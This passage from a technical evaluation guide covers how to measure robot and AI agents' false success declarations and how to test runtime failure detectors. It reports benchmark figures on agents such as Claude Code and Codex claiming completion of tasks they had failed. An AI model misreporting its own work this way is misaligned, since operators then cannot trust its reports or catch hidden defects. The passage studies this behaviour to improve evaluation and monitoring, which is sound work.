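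The smaller the divisor, the more an error in the specificity shifts the corrected result. For the judge above, the divisor is 0.85, and an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the result by about one point. A judge with 60% balanced accuracy has a divisor of only 0.20, and the same error shifts the result by almost five points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises checking the divisor before trusting any corrected figure.

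Lee and colleagues show that one calibration can work across test sets if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the outcome was correct. Fiedler found that this condition can fail badly. On biology exam questions, the divisor for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. Using the same calibration for different models could even reverse which appeared better.

The same problem can arise with robots because they fail in different ways. Suppose a video judge catches 98% of Loader A's failures, which leave parts on the floor, but only 50% of Loader B's, which leave parts slightly off the pins. Both loaders fail 10% of the time, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both. If the evaluator applies A's calibration to B, B's corrected failure rate comes out at 4.8% instead of 10%, so each system needs its own calibration set.

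### The event log

Later measures of false reports, recovery and human help all depend on knowing what happened and in what order. The log should show when the fault began and the times of any alarm, the stop, each human action, the restart and the system's report. Each entry should also name its source, because several devices contribute to the log. The invented record below shows one of Loader B's failures.

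| Event | Time | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10:14:00.0 | Episode 47, left bracket, rack slot 6, in scope | Line controller |
| Fault onset | 10:14:52.3 (± 0.1 s) | Part slips in the gripper | Overhead video, reviewed later |
| Report | 10:15:09.8 | "Part loaded" | Loader |
| Outcome check | 10:15:11.8 | Not completed: 4.1 mm gap at left pad | Pad sensors on a separate recorder |
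| Alarm | 10:15:14.1 | Left clamp fails to close; no alarm from the loader | Line controller |
| Stop | 10:15:14.3 | Stop command; all motion ends at 10:15:14.7 | Safety controller, joint encoders |
| Human action | 10:21:40 to 10:25:05 | Technician opens gate, removes part, closes gate | Gate switch, video |
| Restart | 10:26:50.0 | Technician presses reset; next episode starts | Line controller |
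| Normal operation | 10:28:06.0 | Next part passes the outcome check | Pad sensors |
| Limits | Whole episode | No breach; peak force 62 newtons | Force sensor, joint encoders |
| Versions | Whole episode | Policy 2.4, controller 5.1, safety program 1.8, outcome check 1.3, criterion 3, limits 2 | Configuration file |

All these devices need a common clock. If the line controller's clock ran five seconds slow, the loader would appear to have reported success after the alarm instead of before it. An evaluator can check that the clocks agree by switching on a lamp that every camera can see and whose circuit every recorder logs. Evaluators usually have to estimate from video when a fault began, so that time needs an error margin. If they cause the fault deliberately, they can use the time they triggered it.

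The log should record version numbers because an update to any component can change the results. A checksum identifies the exact copy of a model file on the evaluator's own computer, but a model hosted online is harder to identify. Chen could name the services he called but could not verify how the providers had routed the requests, so the log should also keep the date, the settings and the full responses.

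## Measuring false success declarations

Loader B's "part loaded" report in the sample log is one false success declaration. Published studies use different denominators to calculate the rate of such declarations.

### Three rates and three denominators

Let N be the number of episodes, C the number that end in a completion claim, M the number that fail the outcome check, and D the number of false declarations. Then

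false declarations per episode = D / N

false-claim share = D / C

claimed-failure share = D / M

In the simulated tests in *RUIBench*, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, attempted 30 tasks once through each of 13 control interfaces, for a total of 390 episodes. It claimed completion in 94.6% of all episodes and in 82.1% of those it failed, and 26.0% of its claims were false. The only whole-number counts that fit these percentages are 369 claims, 117 failures and 96 false declarations, which means that 24.6% of all episodes ended in a false declaration.

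A line controller that receives "part loaded" needs the false-claim share, which is the chance that the report is wrong. An engineer who wants to know whether staff will notice a failure needs the claimed-failure share. A quality manager can estimate how many hidden defects a shift will produce by multiplying the number of episodes by the false declarations per episode.

The per-episode rate and the false-claim share both fall when tasks get easier, even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its failures. If Claude Code completed 95% of its tasks and still declared success on 82.1% of its failures, both measures would fall to about 4%.

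Two of the rates can move in opposite directions. In a further test on three kinds of motion command, Claude Code controlled the robot in three ways: by issuing one action per reply, by issuing a sequence of actions without observing the scene in between, or by writing a Python program that could observe the scene and adapt. Each row covers 90 episodes.

| Form of control | Failed episodes | False declarations | Per episode | Claimed-failure share |
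|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per reply | 38 | 27 | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Sequence of actions | 31 | 24 | 26.7% | 77.4% |
| Program with observations | 22 | 19 | 21.1% | 86.4% |

With programs, the agent had fewer unnoticed failures because it failed less often, but it claimed success in a larger share of its failures. One reason may be that program episodes took a median of 14 replies instead of 29, so fewer failures came from running out of replies.

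### Collecting the report

The evaluator should require the system to end every episode with one of three reports: completed, failed or uncertain. If the system sends no report, the evaluator should log the reason, such as a time limit, a crash or an operator stop. Episodes that end in "uncertain" or without a report still count toward N, and toward M if the task failed, but not as claims.

The system must not learn the result of the outcome check until the whole test is over, or it could repeat that result as its own report. The episode also has to continue after the system reaches the goal, because if it stopped automatically, the system wouldn't have to decide whether it is done. *RUIBench* and Lyu and colleagues' CodeActionBench both hide the result and let the agent decide when it is done.

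An agent can falsely declare success because it doesn't know the tolerance. Lyu and colleagues state the goal of each task but not the thresholds their verifier applies. For the loader, the instruction should include the 0.5 mm limit on the gap. If the production instruction leaves it out, the evaluator can run some episodes with the limit stated and some without, to see how many false claims the omission causes.

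The test software should also store the physical state when the system reports success and again after all motion has stopped. A part may be seated at the time of the report and then slip while the arm withdraws. It still fails the two-second hold, but for a different reason than a part that never reached the pins.

### Separate scores for the task and the report

An agent can also complete a task and fail to report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built VIGIL, a benchmark that scores the physical result and the report separately. They ran 20 multimodal models through the same 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. At each step, a model received one first-person colour image, with no map and no message about whether an action had worked. It could move, look up or down, act on an object at a chosen pixel, or end the episode with a report.

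The episodes fall into eight families of 125. The tasks range from clicking on a visible object within five steps to clearing an obstacle and then operating something behind it within 40. World-state completion is the share of episodes in which the required condition holds at the end. Benchmark success also requires the model's report to match the hidden state.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached almost the same world-state completion, 40.4% and 39.9%, but their benchmark success was 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the required world state in 399 episodes but sent no report in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

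Benchmark success measures missed declarations well, but it gives no extra penalty for false ones, because a failed task scores zero whether the model reports failure or declares success. Chen and colleagues publish enough counts to calculate the other rates for the seven families in which the model must achieve a goal, which total 875 episodes.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | InternVL3.5-38B |
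|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 458 | 286 | 160 | 291 |
| False success reports per episode | 26% | 40% | 74% | 6% |
| False-claim share | 33% | 57% | 81% | 32% |
| Claimed-failure share | 54% | 60% | 91% | 8% |
| Achieved goals without a correct success report | 2% | 5% | 4% | 64% |

Doubao scores much higher than InternVL on benchmark success, but it made about seven times as many false success reports. On a production line that can tolerate idle time but not hidden defects, InternVL might do less harm because it made few claims of any kind. For the same reason, the false-claim share does not show the difference between Gemini and InternVL.

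Chen and colleagues examined ten of the models step by step and found that 65% to 88% of each model's false success reports came when it had made no progress. The model had not moved closer to the target, changed a relevant object or met any other part of the goal. It may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode, and its behaviour alone can't show which. A real machine could catch such reports with simple checks. For example, it could reject "part loaded" if a sensor in the rack shows that the part has never left its slot.

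Late declarations were a smaller problem than missing ones. When the ten models reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first meeting the goal. These averages exclude episodes with no report. An evaluator of the loader can measure the time from when the part first meets the success criterion to the report. Adding a 10-second delay to an 84-second cycle would cut output by about 11%.

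Reports can be wrong even when a task requires no physical work. In the family that tests only whether a model can read an object's state, GPT-5.4 had the object in view at the end of 92.8% of episodes but reported the correct state, such as open or closed, in 72.0%. RoboBrain2.5-4B had the object in view in 94.4% but scored zero because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of naming the state. A short pilot run would reveal such a formatting error before anyone mistakes it for poor judgment.

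Chen and colleagues then tested whether feedback about movement would improve the reports. After each action, the ten models received two extra signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path, but still nothing about the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's world-state completion rose by 13.9 points and its benchmark success by 13.0, so it reported nearly all of the gain. GPT-5.4's completion rose by 4.5 points and its benchmark success by 2.3. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its benchmark success rose by only 0.9, and more of its episodes ended without a report. InternVL's blocked paths fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but it still sent no report in about two-thirds of its episodes.

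Better motion can therefore raise the success rate without making the reports more reliable. Several of these models are old, and all the tests were in simulation, so the percentages are a poor guide to current robots. However, the Claude Code figures show that current agents still make false claims.

### Failures that the agent could have seen

The agents in *RUIBench* had more information and tools than the models in VIGIL. They received colour and depth images, could ask software to detect and locate objects, and got new images from every camera after each reply that moved an arm. The simulation kept running while they reasoned, advancing a fixed eight seconds per reply. They could declare the task done or give up.

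Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, claimed completion in 358 of its 390 episodes (91.8%). Its false-claim share was 21.8% (78 of 358 claims), and its claimed-failure share was 70.9% (78 of 110 failures). The counts also imply that both agents claimed success on every task they completed, so neither had the missed declarations that dominated InternVL's results.

A separate set of 650 episodes used a real robot arm on five of the tasks, with a human operator judging the outcome. The claim rates come only from simulation. Claude Code completed 39.4% of its real episodes. If it declared success on failed episodes as often as it did in simulation, about half of all its real episodes would have ended in a false declaration. This figure is an extrapolation, and real failures may look different to the agent.

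A new copy of GPT-6 Astra, given the instruction, a hint and the agent's last images, caught 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. The analysis covered 23 tasks, excluding six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed.

In one Codex episode, the agent had to stand dominoes in a chain leading to a bell. It mentioned in its closing message that one had fallen, but it didn't conclude that the chain was broken and declared the task done. The same model looked at the images in a fresh context and found the break.

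Claude Code made 69.7% of its false success claims without looking again first, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The harness had already returned images after the last movement, and data on how often the agents looked again before correct claims is missing, so these figures don't establish that another look would have prevented the false claims.

*RUIBench* also tested software checks on single actions, which used the robot's state and camera measurements to judge whether a grasp or placement had worked. The checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. Claude Code then ran 60 episodes in each of three conditions.

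| Condition | Failed episodes | False declarations | Claimed-failure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Check reports failed actions | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Check reports and retries | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The share of failures that the agent declared successes fell in the last condition only because the agent failed more often, while the number of false declarations rose by one. Only 2 of the 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp. Even a reliable check of this kind would miss many errors, because a robot can pick up and put down every domino correctly and still space them too far apart.

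### Comparing results from different benchmarks

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 22 long simulated tasks, each with five starting arrangements, and divided each task into subtasks. For example, the subtasks for setting up a laboratory plate for DNA copying are placing the plate, closing the lid, securing the latch and turning the knob. The study counted a false success declaration when the agent ended the episode or moved on to the next subtask too early. GPT-6 Astra did this in 24% of the subtasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 in 39%.

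These figures are calculated over all attempted subtasks, including successful ones, so they are closest to false declarations per episode and are not comparable to RUIBench's 70.9%. Astra failed roughly 40% of the subtasks it attempted with the same interface. If all its false claims were about subtasks that remained incomplete, it claimed success in somewhat over half of its failures.

Moving on is also a weaker claim of success than a formal report. An agent may proceed because it judged the plate to be in position, or because it gave up on the plate to try to score elsewhere. Some tolerances are also very tight. One beam had to sit within 0.6 mm of its target sideways, and an agent could easily have mistaken a one-millimetre miss for success.

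CodeActionBench uses the whole attempt as its unit and counts only an explicit "done" call as a claim. Lyu and colleagues gave each of nine agents 75 attempts with limited resources. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its attempts, so it could have made at most five false declarations (6.7% of attempts), however poor its judgment. For four of the 25 tasks, the verifier looks for an event during the attempt instead of a final state, so a judge that sees only the last image can't assess claims about those tasks.

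*ICLWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra declared completion in 24% of failed robot runs, compared with 70.9% for the same model in *RUIBench*. Both figures are shares of failed runs, so a difference in denominator can't explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is the limit on time and number of actions. An agent that reaches a limit before it claims success adds to the failures but not to the false declarations. Suppose a tighter limit had cut off two-thirds of Codex's 78 false declarations in RUIBench. Only 26 of its 110 failures would then have ended in a false declaration, or 24% instead of 71%, even though its judgment had not changed.

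Sharma and colleagues observed this effect in the other direction. On five tasks, many of Astra's failures at first occurred because the agent stuck with a bad approach until it reached a limit. After the agent read a record of one successful episode, its average score rose from 53.5% to 73.0% and fewer attempts ran out of time. False claims of success ended 12 of 50 attempts both before and after this change, so they made up most of the remaining failures.

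The share also depends on the kind of failure. An agent is more likely to report that a part is on the floor than that it is 2 mm off its pins, so a test with obvious failures will produce a lower share. The control interface changed Claude Code's share by 15 points within RUIBench, and the set of reports an agent can choose from could also affect it. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need to know how each failed run ended in both tests, and then rerun the same tasks with the same limits.

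### When the policy makes no claim

When a VLA policy outputs only joint movements, the success declaration comes from another component on the production line, the one that signals the next machine to start. The evaluator should test that component together with the policy and record its name in the log.

A timer is the simplest such component. If it signals completion after 84 seconds regardless of the result, the claimed-failure share is 100% and the false-claim share equals the failure rate. For a policy that completes 90% of its tasks, one signal in ten is false.

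Some policies have an extra output that signals the end of the task. If all the recorded demonstrations ended in success, the policy may have learned to base this signal on the arm's final posture or the usual duration of the task instead of the position of the part. An evaluator can test this by removing the part from the gripper halfway through an episode. If the policy completes the motion over an empty fixture and still signals success, the signal does not depend on the position of the part.

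A separate success detector, such as a camera model or a set of sensors, can do better. Let p be the policy's success rate, c the share of completed tasks that the detector accepts and q the share of failed tasks that it accepts. Then

false-claim share = (1 − p) × q / [(1 − p) × q + p × c]

With p = 0.90, c = 0.95 and q = 0.20, the false-claim share is 2.3%, compared with 10% for the timer, but the detector fails to declare 5% of completed tasks.

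These values apply only if the detector judges each episode once. A detector that checks once a second and stops the episode at its first positive result has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts an unfinished task in 1% of checks, and its errors are independent, it will make a false declaration in 57% of 84-second episodes that never succeed. Real errors tend to repeat on similar images, so the true figure would be lower. Requiring several positive results in a row, or checking only after the arm has withdrawn, reduces the problem.

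### Ways to reduce false declarations

The easiest safeguard, telling the agent not to claim success without evidence, seems to do little. VIGIL's standard prompt contains two such warnings. When Chen and colleagues removed them for 20 open-weight model configurations, benchmark success changed by at most 4.8 points, and the models kept their typical patterns of false or missing reports.

Experience with the task doesn't help much either. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the successful example raised Astra's score but didn't change the number of false claims. Written instructions that the agent revised after seeing its graded attempts also left the number unchanged, with 13 of 50 attempts ending in a false claim.

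A better view of the scene modestly reduced false success claims. Sharma and colleagues compared plain camera and depth images with an interface that lets the agent inspect a three-dimensional reconstruction and preview each movement. With the interface, false claims fell by 4 points for Astra and 5 for Claude Fable 5.1. This was the main benefit for Astra, whose success rate rose by only 1.5 points while its cost per attempt rose from $13.89 to $31.84.

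Requiring a second observation before the agent reports would be easy, but the evidence that it would reduce false success claims is indirect. In RUIBench, the final images contradicted most of the false claims, but the agents already had those images. An evaluator could test the requirement by applying it to a random half of the episodes, using a different camera for the second observation if possible. If the rate of false claims is no lower in those episodes, the agent is misjudging what the images show, and more images won't help.

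The evidence is stronger for a fresh check of the whole task. If the judge in *RUIBench* had been able to block Claude Code's claims, and had performed as well on all 30 tasks as on the 23, it would have stopped about 67 of the 96 false claims and 13 of the 273 true ones. The share of claims that were false would have fallen from 26% to about 10%. The actual result would probably have been worse, because the seven excluded tasks are harder to judge. The analysis also used finished episodes, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a rejection.

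Some agents would benefit from another try. In Sharma and colleagues' tests with the three-dimensional interface, when Astra had the right approach but failed because it was imprecise, its next try succeeded 33% of the time. But if an agent can resubmit the same bad result until the judge accepts it, the check becomes much less useful. The test protocol should state the limit on resubmissions.

Some errors are too small for the cameras to detect. In RUIBench's T-shirt folding task, an error of 2 cm covers about eight pixels in the main camera image. The loader's tolerance is one-fortieth of that distance, so it needs contact or distance sensors at the pads. None of the experiments above measured how much such sensors reduce false declarations, but the case for using them to detect a gap under a metal part is simple enough that a designer can fit them first and measure the effect afterwards.

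The last option is to let the system abstain. A claim is worth making only if the expected cost of being wrong is lower than the cost of an inspection. If an unnoticed failure costs u, an inspection costs k, and the system puts the probability of completion at P, it should claim success when

P > 1 − k/u

When u is 20 units and k is 1, the threshold is 95%. This only works if the probability is accurate, meaning that about 95% of the episodes the system rates 95% likely to be complete are in fact complete.

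Current agents may rarely report failure, even when they can. VIGIL lets agents report failure, and subtracting the correct and false reports from the total gives the number of accurate failure reports. GPT-5.4 accurately reported failure in about 108 of 708 failed episodes, Claude Sonnet 4 in about 13 of 748, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 6 of 423. Neither VIGIL nor RUIBench lets agents report "uncertain", so neither can show whether agents would choose it more readily than "failed".

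### Scoring a system that stays silent

A supplier can eliminate false declarations by building a system that never claims success. The system's per-episode rate and claimed-failure share would both be 0%, and its false-claim share would be undefined because it would have no success claims. A system that always reports "uncertain" would get the same results.

The evaluator therefore needs a fourth number, the declared-completion share, which is the fraction of completed tasks that the system reports as complete. A silent system scores 0% on it. A system that always claims success scores 100%, but its claimed-failure share is also 100%. If a system makes claims at random, without regard to the outcome, the two shares will be about equal. The difference between them shows how much the report depends on what really happened:

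declared-completion share − claimed-failure share

For the seven goal families in VIGIL, this difference is about 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35 for Doubao, 28 for InternVL and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4, which claimed success almost regardless of the outcome. In RUIBench, the difference is 29 points for Codex and 18 for Claude Code. The two benchmarks have different tasks and limits, so comparing their results would not be fair.

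The difference should not replace the two shares, because it treats a missed completion and a hidden failure as equally serious. A system could also improve its score by stalling until the time limit whenever it has difficulty with a task. Stalling is better than falsely reporting success, but it wastes production time, and the evaluator will see it only if the results list how every failed episode ended.

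For the loading arm, a purchase specification might require the system to declare success within two seconds for at least 98% of seated parts and to report no more than 5% of its failures as successes. At a 90% success rate, the 5% limit would allow at most five false success declarations in 1,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes would yield only about ten failures, far too few to confirm that limit.

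## Testing detectors that flag failures during operation

A failure detector raises an alarm during an episode, so that the arm can stop, try again or wait for a technician. A completion report comes only at the end, too late to prevent a dropped part. A detector is useful only if it catches failures early and rarely interrupts good work, so evaluators have to test it separately from the policy it monitors.

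### From readings to an alarm

At each step of an episode, the detector turns its inputs into one number, the failure score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The inputs can be camera images, the policy's actions, activity inside the policy's network, or forces.

A vision-language model can classify whether the task is going well from the images so far, but it is slow. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, timed one at 2.3 seconds per step in a simulated test. A small network that used the policy's internal activations took 0.001 seconds and had a higher balanced accuracy, 84% against 71%.

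A robot's planned actions can reveal trouble because many policies plan a chunk of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans therefore overlap in time, and a large disagreement where they overlap suggests that the policy is unstable. An earlier method called STAC measures this disagreement by sampling many plans at each step. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran STAC with 256 samples. Each step took 1.45 seconds, and the alarms mostly came after the average successful episode would have ended.

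*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used a single plan per step and also measured the size of the movements, since a frozen arm barely moves and a flailing one moves a lot. A detector trained only on these signals scored failed episodes above successful ones 74% of the time for one policy, π0-FAST, but only 30% of the time for another, π0. Guessing would give 50%. The results probably differ because the two policies fail differently. π0-FAST tends to swing about wildly, while π0 tends to repeat the same failed grasp with movements that look smooth and consistent.

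Internal activations are the numbers that a policy's network computes as it turns an observation into an action. Reading them is fast, but the evaluator needs access to the network, which the supplier may not allow. The activations also depend on the policy's cameras, so a camera knocked out of position can cause errors in both the policy and the detector.

For the loading arm, a force sensor would probably help most, since small gaps are hard to see. The detectors in the tests below don't use one, though Xu and colleagues name touch and sound as possible inputs. They also found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a detector would detect a dropped part but might well miss a small gap under a seated part.

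### Learning from failures or only from successes

FAIL-Detect, a method by Xu and colleagues, learns what normal operation looks like and treats anything unfamiliar as a failure. Its best-performing failure score comes from a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. When the network converts an unfamiliar observation, the resulting numbers tend to be unusually large, and the score is the sum of their squares.

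This approach needs no failed episodes, which can be expensive to collect and hard to list in advance. For example, one policy that had to put a square on a peg failed by dropping it early or late, never picking it up, or leaving it tilted in various ways. But an unfamiliar scene could raise the score even when the robot is succeeding, such as when the arm perfectly seats a bracket in a new colour.

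The alternative is to train the detector on labelled successes and failures, so that it learns what separates them. *SAFE* (2025) argues for this approach for VLA policies because they often face new tasks and may complete them. Its detector did better than the FAIL-Detect score on simulated tasks that the detectors had not trained on. However, the FAIL-Detect score had been adapted to learn from failures as well, so the comparison does not show which kind of training is better. A detector trained on failures can also miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data.

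### How SAFE computes its score and threshold

Each time the policy plans, SAFE takes the activations from the network's last layer, just before they become actions, and combines them into one list of numbers, e. A small network g then turns the list into a single value, which the function σ squeezes to between 0 and 1. The running score is the sum of these values so far:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

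This score can only rise, slowly in a good episode and faster in a bad one. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Its score is between 0 and 1 and can also fall.

Training needs only one label per episode, success or failure. It pushes the score up at every step of failed episodes and down at every step of successful ones. Training usually takes less than a minute, and the detector adds under a millisecond to each step.

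Because the sum grows even when all goes well, a fixed threshold would be too high early in the episode or too low late in it. *SAFE* therefore uses functional conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold for every moment from the scores of successful episodes. Xu and colleagues describe the construction in detail:

1. Collect successful episodes for calibration and split them into two groups.
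2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ_t at each time t, and a width w_t that reflects how much the scores vary at that time.
3. For each episode in the second group, find how far its score ever rises above the mean, measured in widths. This is the largest value of (s_t − μ_t) / w_t over the whole episode.
4. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these largest values are no greater than h.
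5. Set the threshold at μ_t + h × w_t.

Suppose successful episodes of the loader have a mean score of 3.0 after 40 seconds, with a width of 0.5, and step 4 gives h = 2.4. The threshold at 40 seconds is then 3.0 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 4.2. The engineer chooses α, and a smaller α raises the threshold and produces fewer alarms. The exact form of the method needs at least 1/α − 1 episodes in the second group, which is 19 when α is 5%.

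### What the threshold guarantees

If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions as the calibration episodes, the probability that it triggers an alarm at any point is at most α. The bound covers the whole episode because step 3 uses each episode's largest rise. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a false-alarm rate above α.

The calibration uses no failed episodes, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. For example, a detector whose score never changed would satisfy the bound without catching any failures.

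α limits the share of successful episodes that trigger an alarm. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common failures are, so an α of 5% does not mean that 95% of alarms are real. *SAFE* describes an alarm as a failure declared with "nominal confidence 1 − α", which a reader could misinterpret in this way.

The bound can fail when conditions differ from those in calibration. *SAFE* set thresholds on tasks that the detector had trained on and then tested it on new ones. In three of five benchmarks, the false-alarm rate was higher than α.

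Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set the detector's threshold by testing many candidates on successes and failures. They keep those for which the data show, at a chosen confidence level, both that false alarms stay below one limit and that the share of failures flagged by the time they begin stays above another. If no threshold qualifies, the evaluator has no evidence that the detector can meet both limits.

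Both limits held in every run where the method approved a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for the older detectors. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held less often, in 40% to 86% of approved runs, compared with at most 21% for the older detectors. The method requires failed episodes in which someone has marked when the failure began.

### Error rates and a day of 1,000 tasks

Four measures describe how a detector performs at a given threshold:

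- missed-failure rate: the share of failed episodes with no alarm
- false-alarm rate: the share of completed episodes with an alarm
- alarm precision: the share of alarms that occur in failed episodes
- detection delay: the time of the alarm minus the time of fault onset, which is negative if the alarm comes first.

Suppose the loader attempts 1,000 tasks in a day and fails 5% of them. Its detector catches 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

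| | Failed tasks | Completed tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, a precision of about 30%. If a technician needs three minutes to respond to each alarm, the day's alarms take almost seven hours, nearly five of them spent on tasks that were going well. Staff who learn that most alarms are false may also respond more slowly to the real ones. The detector is still informative, since only 1.2% of the tasks without an alarm fail.

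With p for the failure rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

alarm precision = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Published tests often contain a far higher share of failures than a production line would. The real-robot test in *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures per task. With that mix, the loader's detector would have a precision of 89% without any change to the detector. Precision falls when the policy improves. If the loader failed only 1% of its tasks, there would be 8 true alarms and 99 false ones.

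An evaluator also has to decide how to score an alarm raised when an arm fumbles a part, then recovers and completes the task. If the evaluator scores the whole episode, the alarm is false because the task succeeded. Ma and colleagues instead scored each step and labelled the steps between the error and the recovery as failing, so an alarm during the fumble would be correct. For the loader, the choice should depend on whether a technician would have wanted to know about the fumble.

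### Choosing a threshold from costs

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good work. To find the right balance, the evaluator needs a cost for each kind of error. Over N tasks, the cost of the detector's errors is

cost = N × [p × (1 − d) × m + (1 − p) × f × a]

where m is the amount that catching a failure saves and a is the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier cost model, a visible failure cost 1 unit and an unnoticed one cost 20, so m is 19 if nothing else would have caught the failure. The table below uses invented detection rates for three thresholds, 1,000 tasks, a 5% failure rate and a cost of 1 unit per false alarm.

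| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if m = 5 | Cost if m = 19 | Cost if m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 119 | 399 | 2,019 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 145 | 285 | 1,095 |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 5 | 285 | 310 | 380 | 785 |
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 250 | 950 | 5,000 |

The medium threshold gives the lowest total loss when catching a failure saves 19 units. Moving from high to medium catches ten more failures but adds 76 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one failure exceeds the harm of 7.6 false alarms. Moving from medium to low catches only five more failures and adds 190 false alarms, so the benefit must exceed the harm of 38. When catching a failure saves only 5 units, the low threshold leads to a greater loss than having no detector.

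With functional conformal prediction, the evaluator can try several values of α and use a set of successful and failed episodes to weigh false alarms against missed failures at each value. A fixed α such as 5% won't necessarily give the best balance. The evaluator then needs to test the chosen threshold on new episodes, because the best of several thresholds tends to perform better on the data used to select it than on later data.

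### Results in simulation and on real robots

Many studies report the ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed episode higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Unlike balanced accuracy, the ROC-AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. The detector in the table had trained on other episodes of the seen tasks but on none of the unseen tasks.

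| Detector | Test | Measure | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Simulation, average of four benchmarks | ROC-AUC | 81% | 78% |
| *SAFE* | Real arm, 13 tasks | ROC-AUC | 87% | 64% |
| Ma and colleagues | Simulation, π0 policy | ROC-AUC | 86% | 82% |
| Ma and colleagues, recurrent version | Simulation, OpenVLA policy | ROC-AUC | 61% | 56% |
| Park and colleagues | Simulation, OpenVLA policy | Balanced accuracy | 85% | 83% |
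| Park and colleagues | Real arm, cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 91% |
| Park and colleagues | Real arm, kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% |

SAFE lost about 3 points on unseen tasks in simulation but 23 points on the real arm. Its real tasks ranged from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, and *SAFE* suggests that such different tasks don't share a pattern of failure. Park and colleagues got much better results on unseen real tasks. But when they ran the simpler version of SAFE on those tasks, it also did well, with a balanced accuracy of 80% on the cubes and 88% in the kitchen. The choice of tasks therefore seems to explain part of the gap between the two studies.

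The number of training tasks may also matter. For OpenVLA in the same ten-task simulation, SAFE's simpler version scored 73% on unseen tasks after training on seven tasks, but 55% in the test by Ma and colleagues, after training on three, though the two tests also differed in other ways. A buyer can still expect a detector to do worse on a new task than a published average suggests, especially if the supplier trained it on only a few tasks.

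Xu and colleagues report that detectors trained only on successes reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best of several scores in each test, so someone who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

Episode length can also inflate a detector's results. One simulator stops an episode as soon as the task succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting seconds. To prevent this, *SAFE* compared scores only up to the length of the shortest episode of each task. An evaluator can also use a simple timer as a baseline. If a detector doesn't outperform the timer, the test provides no evidence that it is useful.

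Another simple baseline is to raise an alarm in every episode. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a real arm with changed lighting, clutter, objects and wording. It reported the F1 score, which is high only when both the detection rate and alarm precision are high. With the π0 policy, constant alarms scored 0.73 and the best detector scored 0.58. These figures are averages over nine values of α, some of which nobody would choose, so a detector with a well-chosen threshold could do better. The score for constant alarms implies that about 58% of the episodes failed. If only 5% had failed, constant alarms would have scored about 0.10.

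### Early enough to act

Even an accurate detector is no help if its alarms come too late. In Loader B's event log, the false success report came 17.5 seconds after the part slipped, and the first alarm came 21.8 seconds after the slip. Most of the tests above would have counted a detector that raised its alarm after 20 seconds as correct, even though the false report would already have gone out.

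The deadline for an alarm is the time of the harm minus the time needed to respond. If a slipped part hits the fixture three seconds after the slip and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to halt, the alarm has to come within 2.6 seconds of the slip. The evaluator should report the share of all failures that the detector catches by the deadline. Mean delay can mislead because it leaves out missed failures, which have no delay.

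Published figures on alarm timing often use reference points other than the start of the failure. Xu and colleagues measured the alarm time from the start of the episode and compared it with the average length of a successful episode, which doesn't show how long the fault had lasted before the alarm. Ma and colleagues marked the onset of each failure by hand. At their detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm time was earlier than the average onset, but that could also happen if half the alarms were much too early and the other half slightly too late.

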